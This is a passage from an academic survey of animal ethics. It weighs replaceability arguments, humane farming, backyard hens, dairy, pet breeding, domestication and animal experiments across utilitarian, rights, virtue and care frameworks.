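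In *Against Animal Replaceability*, Ricardo Miguel argues that even a utilitarian who holds the total view can reject replaceability. Suppose a marksman shoots an escaped lynx, and another lynx gives birth the same day. The cub's happy life is not a consequence of the killing, so it does not make up for it. Miguel argues that a farmer's next lamb is not a consequence of killing a sheep either, since the farmer also has to breed the lamb and look after it. His principle is that a result requiring several actions is not a consequence of any one of them alone.

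This principle excludes too much. If I hand a gun to a man who says he is going to shoot his wife, her death requires his action as well as mine, but it would be strange to judge what I did without considering her death. Miguel also concedes that the replaceability argument may succeed if we judge whole sequences of actions instead of single ones. This seems a natural way to judge a farmer, who plans the breeding and the killing together.

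### Singer's attempt to protect persons

Singer wanted to accept replaceability for some animals but not for people. In *Practical Ethics*, which he wrote as a preference utilitarian, he argued that a merely conscious animal has no desires about its future, so the birth of another animal makes up for its death. A self-aware person wants to go on living, and the birth of someone else does not compensate for frustrating that desire.

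The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart asked why, if other people's stronger desires can outweigh one person's desire to live, the desires of newly created people can't outweigh it too. Singer replied with the debit view of preferences. Creating an unsatisfied desire is like entering a debit in a ledger, and satisfying it merely cancels the debit. We do not make ourselves thirsty just because there is plenty of water to drink. On this view, creating people and then satisfying their desires adds nothing that could make up for killing someone.

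McMahan (2025), in *Are animals – and persons – morally "replaceable"?*, argues that the debit view makes every life look bad. We begin life with no desires. If satisfying a desire only returns us to where we were before we had it, getting what we want never makes us better off. But nobody gets everything they want, so we all end up with some debits. On this view, it would be wrong to have children, however happy they would be.

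Thirst is also an unusual example, because we normally want water only if we are going to be alive, but a desire to write a novel or raise a family can be part of what makes life worth living. McMahan quotes Bertrand Russell's remark that being without some of the things we want is an indispensable part of happiness.

Singer recognised that the debit view seemed to condemn having children. He answered that lives also contain things that are good whether or not anyone wants them, such as pleasure, love and friendship. McMahan replies with a dilemma. If these goods can outweigh the desires that a new person will fail to satisfy, having children is permissible, but the same goods in enough new lives could outweigh an existing person's desire to live, so people are replaceable after all. If no amount of these goods can outweigh a frustrated desire, people are not replaceable, but having children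 is wrong.

This seems to me a decisive objection to Singer's combination of views. Singer has since become a hedonist, which removes the special protection he gave to persons' desires. Delon thinks hedonism commits him to accepting that persons are replaceable in principle, although McMahan finds the discussion in Singer's later book with de Lazari-Radek inconclusive. McMahan thinks replaceability depends little on whether we value pleasure or preferences, and mainly on whether we count the welfare of beings who will exist only if we create them.

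### Two women and the Non-Identity Problem

Singer argued that we should count this welfare, using an example from Derek Parfit. A pregnant woman learns that her fetus has a condition that will make her child's life worse, though still worth living. She could cure it by taking a pill with no side effects, but does not bother. Another woman learns that if she conceives now, her child will have the same condition, but if she waits three months, she will have a healthy child. She does not wait.

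Both women seem to act equally wrongly, but only the first woman's child can complain that its mother made it worse off, because the second woman would have had a different child if she had waited. This is the Non-Identity Problem. Singer concluded that we should give weight to the lives of those we could create, and that this takes us closer to accepting replaceability.

McMahan agrees that the example is a problem for anyone who counts only those who will exist anyway, but he denies that it supports replaceability. The second woman will have one child whatever she decides, whereas if a farmer kills a sheep and breeds another, two sheep will have lived instead of one. Reasons that are equally strong when the number of individuals stays the same may not be equally strong when it changes.

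McMahan tests this by comparing saving a twenty-year-old, who will then live to eighty, with creating a new person who will live to sixty. Each provides sixty years of good life, but hardly anyone thinks we have as much reason to create the new person as to save the twenty-year-old. The case of the two women shows that possible lives matter when we choose between them, but not that creating a life matters as much as saving one.

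### McMahan's limited replaceability

McMahan still thinks that some beings are replaceable in some circumstances. If a fetus has an incurable condition that would make its life short and difficult, he thinks a woman can have a moral reason to end the pregnancy and conceive another child. The fetus has only a very weak interest in its future, and the good life of the other child can outweigh it. To be consistent, he applies the same reasoning to newborn infants, which many people will find much harder to accept.

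He agrees with Singer that we have some reason to create a being that will have a good life, but he thinks we have a stronger reason to give the same benefits to a being that already has an interest in them. Whether killing and replacing the sheep is justified depends on how much stronger that reason is. If the smallholder kills the first sheep at two, the four replacements will enjoy 80 units in total. Suppose a unit in a newly created life counts for half as much as a unit of existing interest. The replacements then count for 40 and the first sheep's discounted interest for 8, so replacing it is justified. If a unit in a new life counts for only a twentieth as much, the replacements count for 4, and the smallholder should spare the sheep.

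On these figures, replacement becomes justified when the welfare of new lives counts for more than a tenth of its full weight. If the first sheep were as strongly connected to its future as an adult human is, its interest would be worth close to 80, and the welfare of new lives would have to count for nearly its full weight. McMahan gives no such numbers, so we cannot tell from his theory alone whether humane farming is justified.

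These sums do not fully protect people either, since we could always imagine creating enough happy new people to outweigh one existing person's interest. McMahan therefore gives up utilitarianism and adds moral constraints against killing, which are stronger for beings with higher moral status. These constraints never permit replacing a person in practice, but they allow replacing some animals.

### Counting only those who will exist anyway

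A utilitarian could instead adopt the prior-existence view, on which we should benefit only those who exist or will exist whatever we choose. According to Delon, the philosopher Tatjana Višak uses this view to reject replaceability. Animals that never exist have no welfare, so creating an animal does not benefit it. We should make existing animals as happy as possible, not create as many happy animals as possible. On this view, the smallholder compares 100 units for the first sheep with 20, and the other sheep do not count in favour of killing it.

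The view makes it hard to explain why creating an animal with a miserable life would be wrong. Suppose a company could breed a hen whose genes guarantee pain from hatching until death. The hen will not exist unless the company breeds it, so on this view its suffering seems to give the company no reason not to breed it. Once the hen hatches, the company must relieve its pain if it can, but this duty does not help a hen whose pain cannot be relieved.

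One natural answer is that a life of constant pain is bad for the hen, even though we cannot say that never existing would have been better for it. McMahan (2008), in *Eating animals the nice way*, allows us to say this. But we can then also say that a happy life is good for a sheep. If the hen's bad life gives us a reason not to create the hen, we need to explain why the sheep's good life does not give us a reason to create the sheep. McMahan wrote that he knew of no satisfactory explanation. A utilitarian who simply accepts this difference can reject both replaceability and the breeding of the miserable hen, but has not explained the difference.

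### Humane farming

Belshaw asks whether we would prefer a short, good life with a painless death or no life at all. McMahan thinks this is the wrong comparison when a farmer is about to kill a pig. The pig had no interest in being created before it existed, but it now has an interest in staying alive. If the farmer could justify killing the pig because it owes its life to him, parents could justify killing their children in the same way.

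McMahan imagines an animal that would provide one meal each for twenty people. They would gain only the extra pleasure of eating meat instead of a meal without it. The animal enjoys eating too, and it would have eaten several times a day for years. McMahan thinks its interest in continuing to live is greater than the people's combined interest in eating it, even after a large discount for its weak connection to its future.

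A farmer might reply that we should judge the whole practice, which gives animals good lives, not just the killing. McMahan answers that we have to justify each act when we do it, even if it belongs to a good policy. He gives an example from nuclear strategy. It might be permissible to threaten a country with annihilation to deter it from attacking, but if it attacks anyway, it would be wrong to carry out the threat when that could no longer achieve anything.

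McMahan accepts that this leaves an odd possibility. If scientists could create animals whose genes made them die young while still healthy, farmers could give them good lives and then collect their bodies without having to kill them. He finds it hard to see what would be wrong with this, but he is uneasy because it seems wrong to create people who would die at fifty so that others could use their organs.

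Belshaw is right that we cannot give lifelong care to tens of billions of farm animals or turn them loose, but farmers can stop breeding so many. McMahan thinks that if we create an animal that cannot look after itself, we have duties to care for it. Engster similarly holds that we take on duties by making animals dependent. Belshaw also values rare breeds and the traditional countryside, which are reasons to keep some sheep in the fields, but not necessarily to kill them young.

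Varner, who follows Hare's two-level utilitarianism, gives a more limited defence of humane farming. Delon explains that Varner divides sentient beings into three groups. Persons can tell stories about their own lives, and Varner thinks we have no good evidence that any animal can do this. Near-persons, such as great apes, elephants, dolphins and scrub jays, have a sense of themselves over time. Merely sentient animals can suffer and enjoy things but lack both abilities, and Varner places most farmed animals in this group. He would forbid unnecessary killing but allow some humane slaughter. He is drawn to a proposal to let bison roam the Great Plains and have ranchers kill selected animals where they stand, with little stress to the herd.

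Delon argues that Varner's own theory gives him reasons to aim for something other than humane meat. Promoting humane meat takes time that could be spent promoting plant-based food. People who eat even small amounts of meat also signal to others that eating animals is normal. Varner wants people to respect animals while thinking of them as replaceable, and Delon doubts that most people can do both. Varner himself says that loving a pet means not thinking of it as replaceable, and it is not obvious why combining respect with replaceability would be easier with a pig.

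A rancher who has spent years with a herd might manage it, but shoppers are less likely to because they encounter the animals only as meat. Delon admits that his predictions are partly speculative, and better evidence about how people's attitudes change could support Varner. Even then, Varner's defense would cover a few ranches but not the billions of animals that people now eat.

### Where rights, virtue and care lead

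Rights theorists reject replaceability more directly. If the first sheep has a right to live, the smallholder cannot respect that right by being kind to a different sheep. Regan, Francione, Cochrane and Korsgaard all oppose killing a healthy pig for food, though their criteria for rights do not all cover the same animals. The time-relative discount matters most for Cochrane, because he bases rights on the strength of interests. Someone who accepted his theory of rights and a steep discount could conclude that a hen has a right not to suffer but no right to live.

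Virtue ethicists can disagree about whether a good meal is reason enough to kill a well-kept animal. Scruton thought it was, and Delon counts him among the philosophers who accept replaceability. But a virtue ethicist could defend a humane farmer without appealing to replaceability, by arguing that killing the animal for a good meal is neither callous nor greedy.

Replaceability is an awkward idea for care ethicists, because they ask us to attend to a particular ewe, and another ewe with an equally good life is a different animal. They still disagree about slaughter, which Donovan opposes and Noddings allows. Those who allow it think care can be compatible with killing or does not extend to every animal, so they don't need to claim that another ewe makes up for the loss of the one killed.

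### Ending a suffering animal's life

The theories come closer to agreeing when death would be good for the animal. Suppose an old dog has bone cancer, painkillers no longer help, and it has a few weeks to live. On the deprivation account, a painless death does not harm the dog, because those weeks would contain far more pain than pleasure. Belshaw can agree, since he thinks pain is always bad for animals. A utilitarian will want to end the suffering. Regan objects to treating animals as resources, but a vet who kills the dog for its own sake does not treat it as one. Hursthouse's compassionate person, who kills a bird that her cat has mauled, would also help the dog to die. A caring owner has a special responsibility not to leave it in agony.

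The philosopher Michael Cholbi defends euthanasia for companion animals by comparing the life an animal would have if it survived with the shorter life it would have if it died now. He thinks the usual reasons for allowing human euthanasia do not carry over easily to pets, since a dog, unlike a human patient, cannot decide that it no longer wants to live. He thinks owners have the authority to choose for their animals because they know the animals well enough to judge how their lives are going.

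This agreement does not cover every killing that people call euthanasia. If a young cat needs a painful operation but would then have many good years, Harman's reasoning supports the operation. Suppose the owner cannot afford it. A utilitarian may think the money would do more good elsewhere, while a rights theorist will be reluctant to let the cat die because others would benefit. A care ethicist will ask what responsibilities the owner took on when she adopted the cat.

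Healthy animals that nobody will take in are a harder case. McMahan observes that even committed animal activists usually favour killing them painlessly, because domestic animals would suffer and die in the wild. Death may be the best available option for a stray dog, but only because nobody has offered it a home, whereas the old dog with cancer would be better off dead even if it had one.

### What animals know about their future

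Better evidence about animals' minds would settle some of these disagreements. If researchers showed that pigs plan for next week and want to survive to carry out those plans, Belshaw could no longer say that death is not bad for pigs, and Varner might have to treat them as near-persons. On the time-relative interest account, a two-year-old sheep whose connection to its future turned out to be 0.5 rather than 0.1 would have an interest worth 40, rather than 8, in its remaining 80 units of welfare.

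The evidence is hard to interpret, however. Bradley mentions a cow that jumped a fence on the way to slaughter and ran a long way. It may have wanted to live, or only to get away from something frightening. A cow that walks over a hill to reach fresh grass seems to have a desire about the near future, but this does not show that it can think about next year. Singer gives most farmed animals, even birds and fish, the benefit of the doubt on whether they have some desires for the future.

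No experiment could show whether a new sheep's happiness makes up for the death of an old one, or whether a weak connection to the future makes a death less bad. Suppose researchers proved that hens live entirely in the present. Belshaw would be right that a hen does not want to be alive next spring, but if that spring would have been good, Bradley could still say that killing her deprived her of it.

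## Using animals without harming them

Suppose a family keeps four hens in a large garden. They pay for the hens' feed and vet's bills, eat their eggs, and will keep looking after them when they stop laying. Nobody will kill these hens, so the objections to painless slaughter do not apply. Francione would still say that the family wrongs them, and Cochrane would disagree.

Anyone who objects to a harmless use has to explain how we can wrong an animal without making its life worse. The family might be treating the hens as mere means, dominating them by owning them, or taking unfair advantage of their dependence.

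### Means, masters and unfair bargains

We often use other people without wronging them. A passenger uses a bus driver to get to work, which is fine as long as she sees the driver as more than a part of the bus. Kant objected only to treating people *merely* as means. Imagine a neighbour who looks after her hens as well as the family does, but plans to kill each one when it stops laying. One hen dies in its sleep the day before the neighbour planned to kill it. She never harmed this hen, but she saw no value in its life apart from the eggs. If she wronged it, the wrong lay in her willingness to kill it once it stopped laying. The family has no such plan, so this objection does not apply to them.

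Domination is harder to avoid. The family decides where the hens sleep, what they eat and whether they raise chicks. *Pets and Power* (Healey 2025), which draws on work with the philosopher Angie Pepper, applies a principle of liberal politics to pets. On this principle, nobody naturally has authority over anyone else, and power over others is legitimate only if it serves their interests rather than the ruler's. Even a kind king cannot justify his rule by saying that he enjoys it. Healey thinks pet owners likewise cannot justify their power by their wish for company.

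People can also take unfair advantage of someone who gains from the deal. A captain who demands a drowning man's house in return for rescuing him leaves the man better off but exploits his desperation. Hens cannot bargain or leave, so we should ask whether they get a fair return for their eggs. An owner who lets a sick hen die because a new one costs less than the vet does not give that hen a fair return. Owners can answer this objection by treating their hens better, but that does not answer the objection about domination, because even a generous owner is still in charge.

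### Buying a hen's freedom

Regan's theory seems to rule out buying chicks from a farm store, because the hatcheries that supply these stores kill the males, and he thinks we should not support industries that violate animals' rights. But *In Defence of Backyard Chickens* (Fischer and Milburn, 2019) argues that even if Regan's theory of rights is correct, we may buy the chicks, raise them in the garden and eat their eggs.

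They begin with Marie-Thérèse Coincoin, an enslaved woman in eighteenth-century Louisiana. A Frenchman bought and freed her, and she later bought several of her own children, a granddaughter and her sister in order to free them. She paid money to slave-owners, but it would be absurd to blame her for it. Similarly, if a corrupt state locked up innocent people at random, we could pay bail for one of them without endorsing the state. Fischer and Milburn apply the same reasoning to chicks:

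1. Most chicks from farm stores have short lives. The breeds on sale can live for at least five years, and some for as many as fifteen, but predators, disease or their owners kill most of them within two or three.
2. A conscientious buyer can give a chick a much longer and better life.
3. We may pay into a corrupt system to rescue one of its victims, if the good we do for the victim is much greater than the support we give the system.
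4. So we may buy the chick, as long as we mean to rescue it and are not mainly after eggs.
5. A hen cannot survive alone, so the nearest we can come to freeing her is to give her a safe home.
6. Eating the eggs she lays there violates nobody's rights.
7. So we may buy chicks and eat their eggs.

The case for keeping hens uncomfortably resembles an argument once made for buying slaves. In 1845 Nathan Rice, who called slavery a great evil, argued that a man could buy a slave, treat him better than his last master had, and keep the benefit of his work. Fischer and Milburn reply that Rice's buyer could have freed the slave, whereas a freed hen would soon be killed by a car or a fox.

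Francione could object that buying a chick treats it as property. Fischer and Milburn answer that the seller treats it as property, while the buyer pays for its release, as someone paying bail does. The buyer will still be the chick's legal owner, but need not think of it as property. This is a good reply if the buyer gives up the privileges of ownership, including getting rid of a hen that no longer lays.

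Premise 3 is less secure, because the hatchery can replace the chicks it sells. Suppose someone orders ten female chicks and the hatchery responds by hatching ten more females. About ten males will hatch with them, which the hatchery will kill. The ten new females will probably go to less careful owners. Fischer and Milburn say that one order may have no effect on how many birds the hatchery produces, and that any effect is indirect and uncertain. But an uncertain effect can still be large on average, as Singer argued about shoppers and chicken farms. Even if the order raises production by only half as much, about five male chicks will die because of it. Coincoin's purchases would be harder to defend if slave traders had captured another person for each one she freed.

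Fischer and Milburn accept that adopting hens from a rescue centre is better than buying them, and defend buying mainly for people who cannot easily adopt. Adoption avoids the problem about demand and leaves their argument about eggs intact. They consider the objection that the eggs belong to the hen. Hens generally do not seem to mind losing their eggs, and even if the eggs are hers, we could think of them as a kind of rent or as her contribution to the household. The comparison with rent is imperfect because the hen never agreed to a tenancy, but it is not unjust to ask children to help with housework, even though they never agreed to join their families.

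Fischer and Milburn would let us use the wool and manure of rescued sheep, but they would not let us kill a rescued hen for meat, even if she had already lived longer than she would have elsewhere.

### What laying does to hens, and what happens to their brothers

The family's hens may be worse off than they look. In *What's Wrong with Animal By-products?*, Varner (1994) explains that a hen will lay almost every day if someone removes her eggs often enough to keep her from becoming broody. Laying this often can make her ill. Surge's *Why don't vegans eat backyard eggs?* describes hens with peritonitis, an abdominal infection that is usually fatal once it spreads, and hens with prolapses, in which part of the reproductive tract protrudes from the body. Surge campaigns against eating eggs, and its examples do not show how common these illnesses are in well-kept flocks, which anyone who claims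 that backyard eggs are harmless needs to know.

Microsanctuary's *Why There Are No Humane Ways to Consume Eggs* recommends giving hens preventive care that stops them from laying, and feeding them any eggs they do lay. If such care is safe and makes hens healthier, an owner who withholds it to keep getting eggs is harming them, even if they are much better off than they would have been on a farm. Once she has taken charge of them, she should compare how they are doing with how they would fare if she looked after them without wanting their eggs. Similarly, a parent who neglects an adopted child's asthma is not excused by the fact that the child would have been worse off in an orphanage.

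How the family treats the hens is a better test of their motives than anything they say. If the vet advises them to stop a hen from laying, they should be willing to do it. Surge reports that some keepers are told to kill hens that eat their own eggs, and no one who followed that advice could claim to be running a rescue.

Commercial egg production harms chickens. Laying breeds grow too slowly to be worth raising for meat, so hatcheries have no use for the male chicks. According to *Nearly Eight Billion Per Year And Counting* (orzechowski, 2026), the industry kills nearly eight billion chicks a year, roughly half of those it hatches, within hours of hatching. *Egg production kills more animals than beef, pork, and lamb combined* (Rosado, 2026) estimates that egg production killed about 14 billion animals in 2024, counting both hens and chicks. People killed about 9 billion land animals other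 than chickens for meat that year. A vegetarian who replaces beef with eggs may therefore be responsible for more deaths.

In-ovo sexing could prevent the deaths of the male chicks by letting hatcheries identify male embryos inside the egg and discard them before they hatch. The Poultry Site's *Canadian firms launch world's earliest in-ovo egg sexing system* (2026) describes a method that works from the fourth day of incubation, when an embryo is very unlikely to feel anything. A sentiocentrist has little reason to object to destroying it then. The Poultry Site's *Australia’s egg industry reaches milestone with first delivery of in-ovo sexed chicks* reports that a breeding company has made Australia's first commercial delivery of chicks sexed before hatching. But about half of all chicks are male, so if hatcheries were still killing roughly that share in the years up to 2024, in-ovo sexing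 had made little difference worldwide by then.

Even if hatcheries sexed every egg, farmers would still kill the hens. In *Animal (De)liberation*, Deckers (2016), who used to help on a battery farm, says that farmers replace their hens after about one and a half to two years of laying. Varner thought egg farmers could largely do without slaughter, because hens go on laying if they moult from time to time. But farmers bring on a moult by keeping hens in the dark and withholding food, sometimes for ten days or more, which Deckers says can make them ill or kill them. Varner suggested a gentler way of imitating winter scarcity. Eggs from such a farm would cost more, and the farmer would also have to feed the hens in their old age.

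### Milk and wool

Cows give milk because they have had calves, and farmers do not want most of the calves. This problem is not visible in a dairy herd grazing in a summer field, which looks much better off than hens in cages. Varner points out that early writers on animal ethics paid dairying little attention. In the first edition of *Animal Liberation*, Singer wrote that persuading people to stop eating meat was more important than condemning them for drinking milk.

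Varner works through an American herd of 75 milking cows, using figures from around 1990. Each cow ideally has one calf a year, and the farmer replaces up to 25 cows a year with young females from the herd. The numbers for one year are:

- Calves born: 75
- Calves kept to replace older cows: 25
- Surplus calves: 75 − 25 = 50
- Animals to slaughter: 50 calves + 25 older cows = 75

If the farmer slaughtered none of them and cattle lived for ten years, the herd would grow to about 750 animals, and he would be milking only 75 of them. In practice, cows calve less than once a year and some calves die young. Even so, dairy cows and calves made up between 13 and 15 per cent of the cattle slaughtered in the United States from 1988 to 1991. Varner describes a dairy cow as a low-grade beef cow whose slaughter is delayed by three years.

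Tzachi Zamir, in *Veganism*, hopes that farmers can use sex-selective insemination to avoid producing unwanted males. This works less well for milk than in-ovo sexing does for eggs, because even if all 75 calves were female, the farmer would need only 25 of them. Without slaughter, a herd can stay the same size only if births match natural deaths, so each cow could have only one calf in her life if all the calves were female, or two if half were male. Farmers could get more milk from each pregnancy by leaving longer gaps between calves, but they would still produce far less than they do now.

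In GBS Schweiz's *Will Kymlicka on Animal Co-Citizens*, the political philosopher says he sees no prospect of an acceptable commercial dairy industry, because commercial dairies depend on keeping cows pregnant and taking away their calves. He can imagine people in a much better world getting a little milk from cows they live with. The slaughter-free Gandhi dairies that Donovan mentions are a step in that direction.

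Wool is easier to take harmlessly, since a sheep with a heavy fleece is better off without it in summer. But sheep need shearing only because breeders gave them fleeces they cannot shed. Kymlicka adds that breeders have given some sheep extra folds of skin, which carry more wool but damage their health. Someone who rescues a few sheep and knits with their wool does no harm, but a farmer harms sheep if he keeps breeding folded skin into his flock.

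### Use or exploitation?

Zamir argues that we can use animals without exploiting them. Yaphe (2008) quotes the distinction in *Liberation Without Prejudice*, a review of Zamir's later book. I use someone if I see them as a means to my own well-being. I exploit them if I am also willing to substantially harm their well-being to improve my own. On this definition, the family uses its hens without exploiting them, while the neighbour who plans to kill hers exploits even a hen that dies before she can kill it, because she was willing to do so.

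Yaphe complains that the distinction between use and exploitation helps only with easy cases. Zamir approves of therapy in which patients spend time with dogs or horses, but thinks it exploits reptiles, birds and dolphins. Yaphe is right that someone unsure about reptiles cannot learn from a definition of exploitation whether a lizard minds being stroked, but that person needs facts about lizards, which no definition could supply. He goes too far in claiming that we can know an act causes suffering only if its victims tell us, since we can find out that a baby has earache even though it cannot tell us.

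Zamir thinks our relations with pets show how we can use animals acceptably. A cat gives up some freedom, and perhaps the ability to breed, in exchange for safety, food and a longer life. He wants farmers to keep hens and cows on similar terms, without killing them when they become unprofitable. He also thinks that giving a creature a good life doesn't justify creating it for the wrong purpose. For example, scientists who created a child to enjoy fifteen happy years and then die painlessly would misunderstand what it is to have a life.

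That condition explains why he rejects humane meat, but it could also count against the farms he defends. Zamir says people can have pleasant lives and still be exploited, as in the film *The Matrix*, where machines breed humans for energy and keep them in a happy illusion. A farmer who breeds hens only for their eggs has a similar purpose. Zamir can reply that the hens are not deceived and get to live as hens. But then the purpose matters less than he suggests, and what the farmer is willing to do to the hens matters more.

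Kymlicka and Donaldson (2014), in *Animals and the Frontiers of Citizenship*, think avoiding harm is not enough. People brought domesticated animals into human society as a caste of servants. When a society has done this to human beings, justice requires it to make them full members, not to send them away. They therefore propose citizenship for domesticated animals. This would include rights to residence, medical care, safe work and retirement, and a say, through people who learn to interpret their preferences, in how society is run. In return, the animals should learn not to bite or knock people over, and may have a duty to contribute in ways that suit them, for instance by grazing around solar panels.

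Their main example is a pair of oxen, Bill and Lou, who ploughed the fields at Green Mountain College in Vermont for ten years. Lou injured his leg, and Bill would not work with another ox. The college decided to kill them and serve them as hamburgers, and turned down a sanctuary that offered to take them for free. Zamir, Francione, and Kymlicka and Donaldson would all condemn this decision, but they disagree about the ten years of ploughing. Francione thinks the college should never have used the oxen. Zamir would ask whether the work harmed them. Kymlicka and Donaldson would also ask whether the oxen liked it, and whether they would rather have pulled carts or done nothing.

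This makes citizenship more demanding than a rule against harm. Guide dogs may live long and healthy lives, but Kymlicka worries about how coercive their training is and how little time they have for play and other dogs. He thinks their work may turn out to resemble slavery. He is happier about a hound that tracks a lost child, since hounds like following scents.

The duty to contribute is the least convincing part of the proposal. Bill has no real duty to plough if he may stop whenever he likes, but if he may not, his citizenship starts to look like forced labour. Kymlicka and Donaldson point out that we already regard small children and people with severe cognitive disabilities as citizens, and find ways to learn what they want. That is a good argument for giving animals the rights of citizens, but we do not usually say that a two-year-old has a duty to work. Kymlicka and Donaldson could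 drop the duty and say instead that animals should have the chance to do work they enjoy.

In a later book, Milburn proposes something similar for hens. He imagines a farm called FairEggs, where hens have workers' rights, including health care and retirement. Salzani and Weisberg (2025), in *Food for Thought*, reply that the hens would still be captives whom the farmer valued mainly for their output, and that people could easily slip back into treating them as products. Salzani and Weisberg would rather turn farms into sanctuaries, where animals do not have to produce anything.

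They also argue that a hen cannot be both a worker and a product, but the product at FairEggs is the egg, and the hen is no more a product than a woman who sells her hair. Their worry about slipping back is more serious, because a farm that has to make a profit will always be under pressure to spend less on old hens. The family with four hens is under much less pressure, so it can eat their eggs and oppose FairEggs without contradicting itself.

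### Should we go on breeding pets?

Francione objects to domestication even when the animals fare well. In Abolitionist Approach's *Pets*, he says he would oppose breeding dogs and cats even if the law gave them a status close to that of children. Most children become independent, but a dog depends on its owner all its life for food, exercise, affection and the chance to relieve itself, in what he calls "a netherworld of vulnerability". He urges people to adopt the animals that already exist, and regards his own rescued dogs as refugees.

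Kymlicka thinks it is a mistake to see dependence as degrading. All of us depend on others at some time, and some disabled people do so throughout their lives without losing any dignity. But Francione can accept this and still object to *creating* dependence for our own benefit. A couple who want company in old age might choose an embryo that will become a happy, affectionate child who never grows up. Most of us would think this was wrong, even though the child could not complain that the couple had made its life worse, since it would not have existed if they had chosen differently.

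The comparison is not decisive, because that child would miss the adult life that most humans have. A dog is not a wolf that failed to grow up, and it may lack nothing that matters to dogs. The comparison works better for animals whose breeding harms them, such as dogs with faces so flat that they struggle to breathe.

Healey reports that Britain had 10.6 million pet dogs and 10.8 million pet cats in 2024, together well above its 14.4 million children. He thinks these animals have an interest in controlling their own bodies and surroundings, which we set back whenever we tie a dog to a lamppost. Ownership also puts them at the mercy of people who may turn out to be cruel. His objection would hold even if dogs were not stunted. An existing dog may need someone to control it for its own good, but Healey thinks this cannot justify breeding another dog with the same need.

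If the dog at the lamppost is bored or frightened, everyone can agree that its owner should treat it better. Healey's argument adds something only when the dog is content. Cochrane thinks liberty is good for most animals only as a means to other things, so he would say that a contented dog loses nothing. Healey would say that it loses control, which matters in itself. This is more plausible for a dog that keeps trying to go its own way than for one that follows its owner from room to room.

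### Letting domesticated kinds die out

If Francione and Healey are right, there will eventually be no pet dogs. A sentiocentrist cannot object on behalf of the breed or the species, because neither can feel anything. Kymlicka agrees that species have no claims of justice, though he would think it a loss if cows or pandas disappeared. He does not expect cows to die out if everyone becomes vegan, because some people would want to keep living with them.

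Zamir thinks a vegan world would be worse for farm animals because there would be fewer of them. He admits that we do not harm an animal by failing to create it, but says that the animals we create would benefit from being created. Utilitarians who hold the total view can count this benefit as a reason to create them. On the prior-existence view, a world with a hundred contented cows is not worse for the thousands more that people could have bred.

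People could make hens die out by not letting any eggs hatch, but to make dogs die out they would have to neuter them or keep the sexes apart. Kymlicka objects that forced sterilisation violates animals' rights. Yet Fischer and Milburn note that he and Donaldson accept limits on breeding where animals cannot control their own numbers. Zamir defends neutering pets on the grounds that they live longer, do not seem to miss what they have lost, and produce fewer unwanted puppies and kittens. If this justifies neutering nearly every dog, it is hard to see why neutering the last few would wrong them, since the operation affects each dog in the same way. The case for keeping some dogs fertile has to rest on the lives of future dogs, or on how much people would miss dogs.

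### Where the frameworks divide

A utilitarian has no objection to a family eating the eggs of its rescued hens if this does not make the hens or other animals worse off. Throwing the eggs away would waste food, and the family might then buy eggs whose production harmed hens more. A two-level utilitarian may be more cautious. John and Sebo worry that thinking of animals as food makes people care less about them, so they might advise the family to feed the eggs back to the hens.

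Rights theorists disagree much more sharply:

| Rights theorists | Eating the eggs of well-kept rescued hens | Breeding more hens for their eggs |
|---|---|---|
| Francione | Wrong, because it uses the hens as resources | Wrong, however well people treat them |
| Fischer and Milburn, working from Regan's theory | Permissible, if the owner puts the hens first | Wrong if it involves killing or suffering; otherwise they leave it open |
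| Cochrane | Permissible | Permissible without suffering or killing |
| Korsgaard | Probably permissible, if a hen could plausibly agree to it | Depends on whether a hen could plausibly agree to the life she would have |
| Kymlicka and Donaldson | Permissible as part of a fair shared life | Not commercially, but perhaps on a small scale in a just society |

Cochrane, Francione, Kymlicka and Donaldson all think hens have rights and would condemn the neighbour who plans to kill her hens. On the family's breakfast, Cochrane is closer to a utilitarian than to Francione. Kymlicka and Donaldson share Francione's opposition to nearly everything that people now do to farm animals. In a passage that Books and Ideas quotes from their book *Zoopolis*, they say that respecting animals' rights would mean prohibiting current practices of farming and the commercial pet industry. But they want to keep domesticated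 animals in our society, while Francione does not want any more of them to exist.

Virtue ethicists would look at how the family behaves when the hens become inconvenient. Someone who enjoys the eggs, pays for a sick hen's treatment and keeps her company when she is too old to lay is neither greedy nor callous. Hursthouse, who would consider risking her life for her cat, evidently sees nothing wrong with having one. A virtue ethicist could still think it selfish to buy a flat-faced puppy because its wheezing sounds sweet, even if the puppy's life will be worth living.

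Engster, who accepts eggs and wool from well-treated animals, would not object to what the family does. Noddings thinks she owes her cat milk and affection because of their relationship, whereas Francione sees a cat's dependence on people as a reason to stop breeding cats. Most care ethicists would side with Noddings, since they regard dependence as an ordinary part of life. But they cannot approve of every loving home. If an owner is out for ten hours a day and her dog howls until she returns, she has to listen to the dog, whose howling may mean that it should live with someone else.

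## Animal experiments and sacrificing some to save others

Animal experiments are the hardest test of whether the frameworks agree. If they stopped, some people might die of diseases that doctors could otherwise have cured, whereas a family that stopped eating its hens' eggs would lose very little. The harm to the animals is also serious, since researchers infect them, poison them and often kill them afterwards. The shared argument against industrial farming depended on the premise that taste, custom and low prices do not justify severe harm, but a treatment for childhood leukaemia is a much better reason than any of those.

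According to *Ethical and Scientific Pitfalls Concerning Laboratory Research with Non-Human Primates*, the laws on animal experiments rely heavily on utilitarianism. US laws passed in 1985 require research institutions to have committees that review proposed experiments. According to Haynes (1996), in *The Muddled Middle*, the committees check that the study has a good purpose and a sound design, that no method without animals could achieve its goals, and that the researchers limit the number of animals and their pain. Critics complain that the committees never ask whether researchers may exploit animals at all.

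### When the benefits outweigh the harm

Suppose researchers want to infect 20 dogs with a disease that also kills people. Each dog will lose 50 units of welfare through suffering and early death. There is a one-in-ten chance that the experiment will lead to a treatment that saves 100 people, each of whom would otherwise lose 500 units. The expected results are:

- Loss to the dogs: 20 × 50 = 1,000
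- Gain to the patients: 0.1 × 100 × 500 = 5,000

A utilitarian should approve the experiment unless the money could do more good elsewhere or another method would hurt the dogs less. If the chance of success were below 2 per cent, the expected gain would be less than 1,000 and the utilitarian should refuse. Regan would forbid the experiment even if success were certain, because the dogs have a right that the patients' gains cannot override.

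In a 1985 exchange with Regan in *The New York Review of Books*, Singer accepted that an experiment on an animal or a human being could be permissible if it reduced suffering enough. *From Mice to Monkeys?* describes other surprising results of ignoring species. Much research on mice with neurodegenerative diseases might be unjustified, while an experiment on a few monkeys might be justified if it transformed human health. Experiments on a few humans would also be justified if they greatly improved the lives of enough monkeys.

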